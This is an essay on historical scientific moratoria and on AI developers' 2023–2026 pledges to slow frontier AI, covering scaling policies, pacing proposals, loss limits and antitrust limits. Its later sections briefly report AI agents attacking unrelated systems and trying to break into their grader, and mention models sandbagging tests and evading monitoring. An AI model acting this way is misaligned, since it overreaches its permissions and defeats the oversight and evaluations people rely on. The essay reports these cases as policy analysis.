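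An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules one day later. The full guidelines followed in July 1976 and set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4). Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

NIH did not loosen the rules substantially until December 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the revised guidelines suggested anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

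The strict rules therefore lasted about four years. NIH relaxed them mainly because experience suggested the dangers were small. Researchers could gain that experience only by doing some of the experiments they had worried about, which the containment rules allowed and a permanent ban would have prevented.

### Why laboratories complied, and what it cost

Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. The pause lasted about seven months and covered a small part of molecular biology, so nobody had to give up a career. NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the later guidelines. Congress debated several bills but passed none.

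If 150 people spent three and a half days at the meeting, it took 525 working days, or about two years of one person's time. Following the rules was a much greater burden. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who had already warned in 1973 that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay cancer research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it needed a P4 facility. The company Genentech used an insulin gene that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines restricted less, and announced that September that bacteria had made human insulin.

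Commercial competition also made it harder for scientists to keep to the rules. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the rat insulin gene and used a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Scientists also lost some control over the debate. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months from mid-1976 while a citizens' panel reviewed them. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as unwilling to say whether he regretted speaking out, given the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed.

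### Edited embryos and He Jiankui

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. The gene-editing method CRISPR, which appeared in 2012, made this feasible for ordinary laboratories. *Trust in Science* notes that the scientists' response closely followed the 1970s pattern of private discussions, a published call for a ban on some uses and then a larger conference. Two Asilomar organizers, Berg and David Baltimore, were among the 18 people who wrote a 2015 article in *Science* that strongly discouraged attempts to make edited babies.

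That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington said such attempts would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad public agreement. Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, and has kept renewing the ban in its spending laws. In 2017, however, a committee of the American national academies wrote that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

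In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born the next year. Several American scientists had known about the project and some had objected privately, but none had made it public. The rest of the world learned of it largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition.

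His university fired him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China's rules on embryo research carried no serious penalty, so prosecutors charged the three with practicing medicine illegally. A Chinese law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although five of the 75 allowed exceptions.

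No one is publicly known to have made another edited baby since. The breach probably strengthened the norm, because it showed that condemnation could end a career and gave governments a reason to adopt penalties. Demand for editing was also weak, because most couples with a known genetic disease can have embryos screened and choose one without it.

Investors now seem to expect a larger market. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the startup Preventive had raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman, and had considered working in countries with looser rules. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing methods for repairing disease genes on lab cells. Both companies present their work as safety research. This is compatible with the 2015 norm, which asked for safety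 evidence, but if the research succeeds, it will meet one of the norm's two conditions. In May 2025, three professional societies for cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium that would hold even if the safety evidence improved.

### Mirror life, a norm that came before the technology

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, digestive enzymes and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly recognize molecules by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them and spread through people, animals and plants.

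In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the warning. The signers included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and experts on immunity and plant disease. Another signer, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks.

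No company was selling mirror organisms, and no laboratory was close to making one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years. Giving up the goal therefore meant a few researchers lost a project, while the recombinant DNA pause had interrupted experiments that were already working.

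Within a year, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other charities paid for further discussions, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025. National governments have moved more slowly. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that in June 2026 some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

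Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports wide agreement that creating mirror organisms would be a mistake, but writes that preventing it is proving difficult. Individual mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make drugs last longer. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, because it could make mirror drugs much more cheaply than chemists can but would also be a major step toward a living mirror cell. A ban on the organism alone would take little away from researchers, but may apply only after most of the difficult work is finished. Banning the ribosome would give more warning, but drug developers would lose a tool they want.

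### How a few people change what others accept

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a typical life cycle for international norms. It begins when "norm entrepreneurs" campaign for a new standard, often at some personal sacrifice. Once roughly a third of countries accept the standard, including those whose cooperation is essential, the others follow quickly, largely to protect their reputations. Eventually people stop debating the norm, and it becomes part of law and professional training. In the campaign against landmines, for example, about 60 countries supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

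Recombinant DNA rules went through the whole cycle in a few years. The norm against gene-edited babies has spread widely, but companies are reopening the debate before people take the norm for granted. Mirror life is still mostly at the persuasion stage. The theory is less useful for predicting success, since Finnemore and Sikkink built it mainly from norms that spread. It also doesn't specify in advance which countries are essential.

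Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea of a tipping point in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired players at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, which both players named at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer, but each group soon settled on one name.

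The researchers then added confederates who used a different name whatever their partners did. When confederates made up less than about a quarter of a group, they had almost no effect. At about a quarter or more, they got most or all of the group to switch to the new name. In one case, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A simplified version of the game shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose each player remembers the last twelve rounds and switches if the new name came up in at least seven. If 15% of partners use the new name, this happens by chance about 0.07% of the time. At 25%, it happens about 1.4% of the time, roughly twenty times as often. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else.

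The players had no reason to prefer one name, however. Suppose instead that matching on the old convention pays *a* times as much as matching on the new one. A player should switch only if the share of partners who use the new one is above

*a* / (1 + *a*).

With equal payoffs, this threshold is half. If the old convention pays three times as much, it is three-quarters, so a committed quarter would rarely persuade anyone to switch. Researchers who give up a profitable line of work are closer to the second case. They can also move to another employer, while the players could not leave the game. The confederates had no special influence, whereas Berg's small group included some of the most prestigious people in its field and soon had the support of the field's main funder.

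A quarter of AI researchers therefore could not necessarily stop a project by refusing to work on it. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but no frontier developer paused.

### Valuable technologies that nobody pursued

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which restraint overcame a strong incentive. To qualify, a case must involve someone who could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that abandons a product because the product might bankrupt it does not count.

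AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It also lists many the group has not investigated, including human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapons. Grace (2022) uses a similar list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* to argue that societies commonly slow valuable technologies over safety or ethical concerns, and that slowing AI would not be a radical departure.

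One objection is that many of these technologies were unprofitable anyway. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats a version of this as the biggest reason for doubt, because it is often unclear who could have profited. If vaccine makers had deliberately infected volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine and finished it a month sooner, many thousands more people might have lived, but the companies would not necessarily have sold more doses. Regulators had little reason to hurry either, since people blame them for approving something harmful much more than for delaying something good.

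Human cloning fits the objection even better. Greely (2020), in *'A real mystery'*, points out that many countries never banned it and that scientists had known for nearly seven years that they could clone human embryos, yet no one had announced an attempt to make a cloned baby. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, the developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge explains that nobody has suggested a good reason to do it. Cloning could not bring back a dead child, for example, because the clone would be a different person.

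Geoengineering is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits by mid-century and cost $1–10 billion a year. A country that received only 5% of the benefit would gain at least $50 billion a year, five times the highest cost estimate. No country has tried, and scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. But most of the benefit lies in the future and other countries might retaliate, which reduces the incentive to try it now. The norm has also weakened before. Climate scientists largely avoided the subject until 2006, when a prominent break with the taboo led to a more than twentyfold rise in papers within two years.

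*Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives many more examples, including nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered. Maas warns that people often assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked, which hides some cases of real restraint. Still, restraint seems to have been easier where development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI companies can sell each new model, so they have a reason to continue even if the final goal is decades away or dangerous.

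### When a norm lasts

In these cases, whether a moratorium held depended most on how much profit it blocked. Scientists gave up mirror life before it had customers, and restrictions on recombinant DNA came under pressure as soon as insulin promised large profits. A norm against something profitable needs a funder, court or regulator that can take away more than the violator would gain.

The number of people who could break the norm matters too. If *n* laboratories could do so, and each has a chance *p* of trying in any year, the chance that none tries in *t* years is

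(1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

Norms can fail even if scientists remain as careful as before, because the number of capable laboratories usually grows as methods get cheaper. If each laboratory had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of a breach each year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 95% with five laboratories and less than 1% with five hundred.

When a breach is visible, others can punish it and governments have a reason to act. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing germ weapons, came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which scientists organized, with the treaty, which governments organized. The treaty was legally binding but had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons program until the early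 1990s. By contrast, gene-edited children are hard to hide if the scientist wants credit for them.

People can learn from a breach only if the first one is survivable. He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed three children, and governments had time to pass laws afterward. A single escaped mirror bacterium might leave them no time, and AI Impacts raises the same concern about a single powerful AI system. Moratoria on technologies like these need legal backing before the first breach. That backing is also easier to get early, because a law against mirror life would put no one out of business today, but if companies had already built products on mirror ribosomes, they would have money to fight it.

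## AI companies' promises to slow down

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. Signers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered xAI earlier that month. They wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to stop.

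No frontier developer agreed to pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's schedule, not committing to a pause. The signers were asking rival companies to stop at the same time, though none could verify that the others had stopped.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei now wants to slow down but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers would not have known what to do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so there was little dangerous behavior to study. This is a fair point about research on the models, but it is weaker as an objection to writing safety rules. Those took legislators years to write, and they could have started sooner.

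### Promises with conditions attached

Companies were more willing to promise to slow down if their models became dangerous. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels. If tests showed that a model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to meet a stricter standard of security and safeguards before releasing it. If Anthropic could not meet the standard in time, it had to pause training. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

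A company gives up almost nothing when it promises to slow down if a model reaches a certain threshold. Keeping the promise becomes harder as a model approaches that threshold, because by then the company has a product to sell and rivals close behind, and it can rewrite its own policy.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

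Anthropic loosened its policy in stages. In the first version, it committed to defining its fourth safety level before it trained a model that reached the third, but it dropped this commitment in October 2024. In May 2025, days before releasing its first model under the third level, it narrowed the security standard to leave out some employees who already had access to systems that handle model weights. In February 2026, it gave up its central promise, to pause on its own, after 29 months. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were pushing ahead.

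The frameworks did change some decisions. Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 although it had not confirmed that the model needed it. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish a framework. They can still weaken their promises, but they must publish a justification for any significant change to the framework.

### What changed in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei fears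 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the attacks. Employees of frontier developers also signed an open letter supporting pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

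Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States would seek coordination with China. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and officials in Washington called it a hoax.

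By 2026, the heads of several leading developers supported slowing down, at least in principle, which was very different from the reaction in 2023. But their endorsements did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped some work before Amodei's essay appeared. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes the company made as a result, including a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

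Anthropic announced most of its measures on November 30, in Amodei's second essay.

| Measure | Size | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | Over |
| OpenAI's pause of training and evaluation for its most capable models | 11 days | Over |
| Anthropic's embedded outside evaluators | Ongoing access | At work |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps improve later ones | 14 days per model | An experiment |
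| Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model | At least 6 weeks | Until January 2027 or later |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | In force |

The evaluators check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Without them, outsiders would have to rely on a company's own claim that it had slowed down, though the evaluators do not slow anything themselves.

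Each time a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could become longer over time.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's delay in pretraining will last until at least January. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wants the time to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. According to Parekh, it is also moving more than 100 technical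 employees to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved.

These steps are small compared with the acceleration that prompted them. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress at the company stopped for six weeks, a year at the new pace would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old one (2 × 46/52). Anthropic would have to stop all progress for 26 weeks a year to return to the old pace. The delay also stops only one training run, while reinforcement learning and the search for better algorithms can continue.

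The measures were also cheap. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, six weeks of compute and infrastructure cost about $4.6 billion, but chips not pretraining a new model can still serve customers or run safety experiments. The company's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect a serious loss, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

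### Five principles for a law

Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps toward a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He proposes five principles:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
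- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes.

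The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement directly, but it delays progress by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs the developer

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

For a model that speeds research up by half (*s* = 1.5), a 14-day wait delays research by less than 5 days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. The delay grows with the speedup from the new model, so the rule has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest. A company could weaken the rule by improving a model in many small steps, each too minor to trigger the wait.

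### A shared limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit on their models until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The limit would be based on pretraining loss and other measurements. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. After each milestone, developers would set a new limit.

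Developers calculate this loss from the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token and *N* is the number of tokens. If OpenAI's published figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 41%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50%.

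Loss is a useful measure because developers already track it and it can show that a model has improved before anyone has invented tests for what the model can do. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute so, unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit does not become outdated as algorithms improve.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. He points out that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which is why o3 scored so much higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, about 0.876, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase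 notes that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from GPT-4's, though GPT-4 was almost three years older. So a loss limit slightly below GPT-4's level, adopted when the 2023 letter appeared, might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress through 2025.

Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily make its loss look worse, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). For instance, it could multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% evenly over every token. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by about 0.105 (−ln 0.9). At the pace Cotra and Denain measured at OpenAI after February 2026, this would hide about eight months of progress.

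Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

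Kaplan would therefore track loss, the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded auditors would verify the numbers. This would close the gap in Pachocki's idea, but capability scores can be unreliable because a model that recognizes a test can deliberately do badly on it.

Comparing companies is an easier problem to solve. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If a company used 30% more tokens for the same text, a model as good as GPT-4o would have a loss of 0.90/1.3, or 0.69, and would seem to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this.

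Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI. Their extreme example of cheating is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to notice egregious tricks. A harder case is a company that changes its training objective for ordinary reasons and worsens its loss figures as a side effect.

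The group worries more that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then get around the limit. Thieves could also steal the unused discoveries that build up under a limit, so the group would also limit research into better pretraining methods. The group still supports Pachocki's idea because a first shared standard would give developers something to strengthen later.

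Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that for most kinds of pause, nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, and nobody is likely to find out soon. A milestone that developers can reach may not show that the next model is safe, and they may abandon the limit before reaching one that would.

### Too little, or the wrong people in charge

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. Suppose that after self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop. If progress halted during the waits, they would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. With the formula above and *s* = 1.5, the delay is only 28 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what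 its competitors do, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would delay large benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so six weeks is a long delay for one company to accept. He also thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions, because its lead is large enough and it has other ways to slow China, such as export controls.

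The numbers only partly support him. With *s* = 1.5, six waits of 90 days would delay American developers by 180 days, enough to erase a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn a good deal from American models. But a law strict enough to satisfy Häggström would almost certainly need China's cooperation.

Much of the disagreement concerns what would happen if one company stopped. If Anthropic did, its customers and researchers could move to OpenAI, and frontier AI would keep advancing with less influence from people who want to slow it. Alternatively, if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down its own research, that would be very strong evidence of danger and might persuade governments to act. The record of conditional promises suggests that no company will shut down its research this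 way, and none has so far.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects that companies should not set the pace of AI. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants an agency to set the waiting period and says society must have a say. Yet the only limits in force so far are those companies chose for themselves. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments, and the public has no way to extend them.

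Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind AI companies' promises to slow down. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. But to have that influence, it also tries to build the best models, which makes its competitors hurry.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

AI companies could break US antitrust law by agreeing with each other to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A company that violates the act can face criminal fines, and customers who sue successfully receive three times their losses.

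A good motive is not a reliable defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The Justice Department has also treated an agreement to delay a technology as illegal. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled.

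Agreements on how to test models are much safer legally than agreements on when to train or release them. A company may also decide on its own to respect a limit that others respect. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as each developer individually adopting common limits. But if the companies negotiate the limits first, a court might still find that they made an agreement.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement under the Act can use their participation as a defense in court. In 2020 the government used the Act to let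 medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of checks on the companies' work, with roles for outside evaluators and for independent oversight by the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu reports that it mentions possible future laws only vaguely, and that Amodei called it "a start".

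The accord committed Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the same general standards as companies that already wanted outside evaluators. It also gives developers a reason to meet. Altman cited it when he endorsed Pachocki's proposal. He said the signers had agreed to establish safety standards and that a discussion of loss could help. The administration sponsored this cooperation, so it is less likely to prosecute it, but the accord does not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the next president. The accord calls for audits and oversight, which companies can adopt without slowing down.

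AI companies' record on earlier promises to the White House suggests what to expect from promises to slow down. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to President Biden on testing and security, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The companies averaged just over half the possible points overall and 17% on protecting model weights. OpenAI scored 83% overall.

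### How long the promises of 2026 may last

A chief executive can order a pause in a day with few other people's consent, so no other way of tightening a constraint on AI takes effect faster. The executive can end the pause just as quickly. OpenAI's two pauses ended within weeks, and Anthropic's delay could end in January. The new measures are better evidence that the companies are worried than the conditional promises of 2023, because they required an immediate sacrifice.

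Embedded evaluators will probably last longer than the pauses. They cost little and do not delay products, and a company that removed them would draw attention. They could also detect a broken promise, which outsiders could not do in 2023. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much less likely to survive as a voluntary measure, because any company that adopted it alone would fall further behind with every new model.

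A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may help a bill based on Amodei's principles. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.
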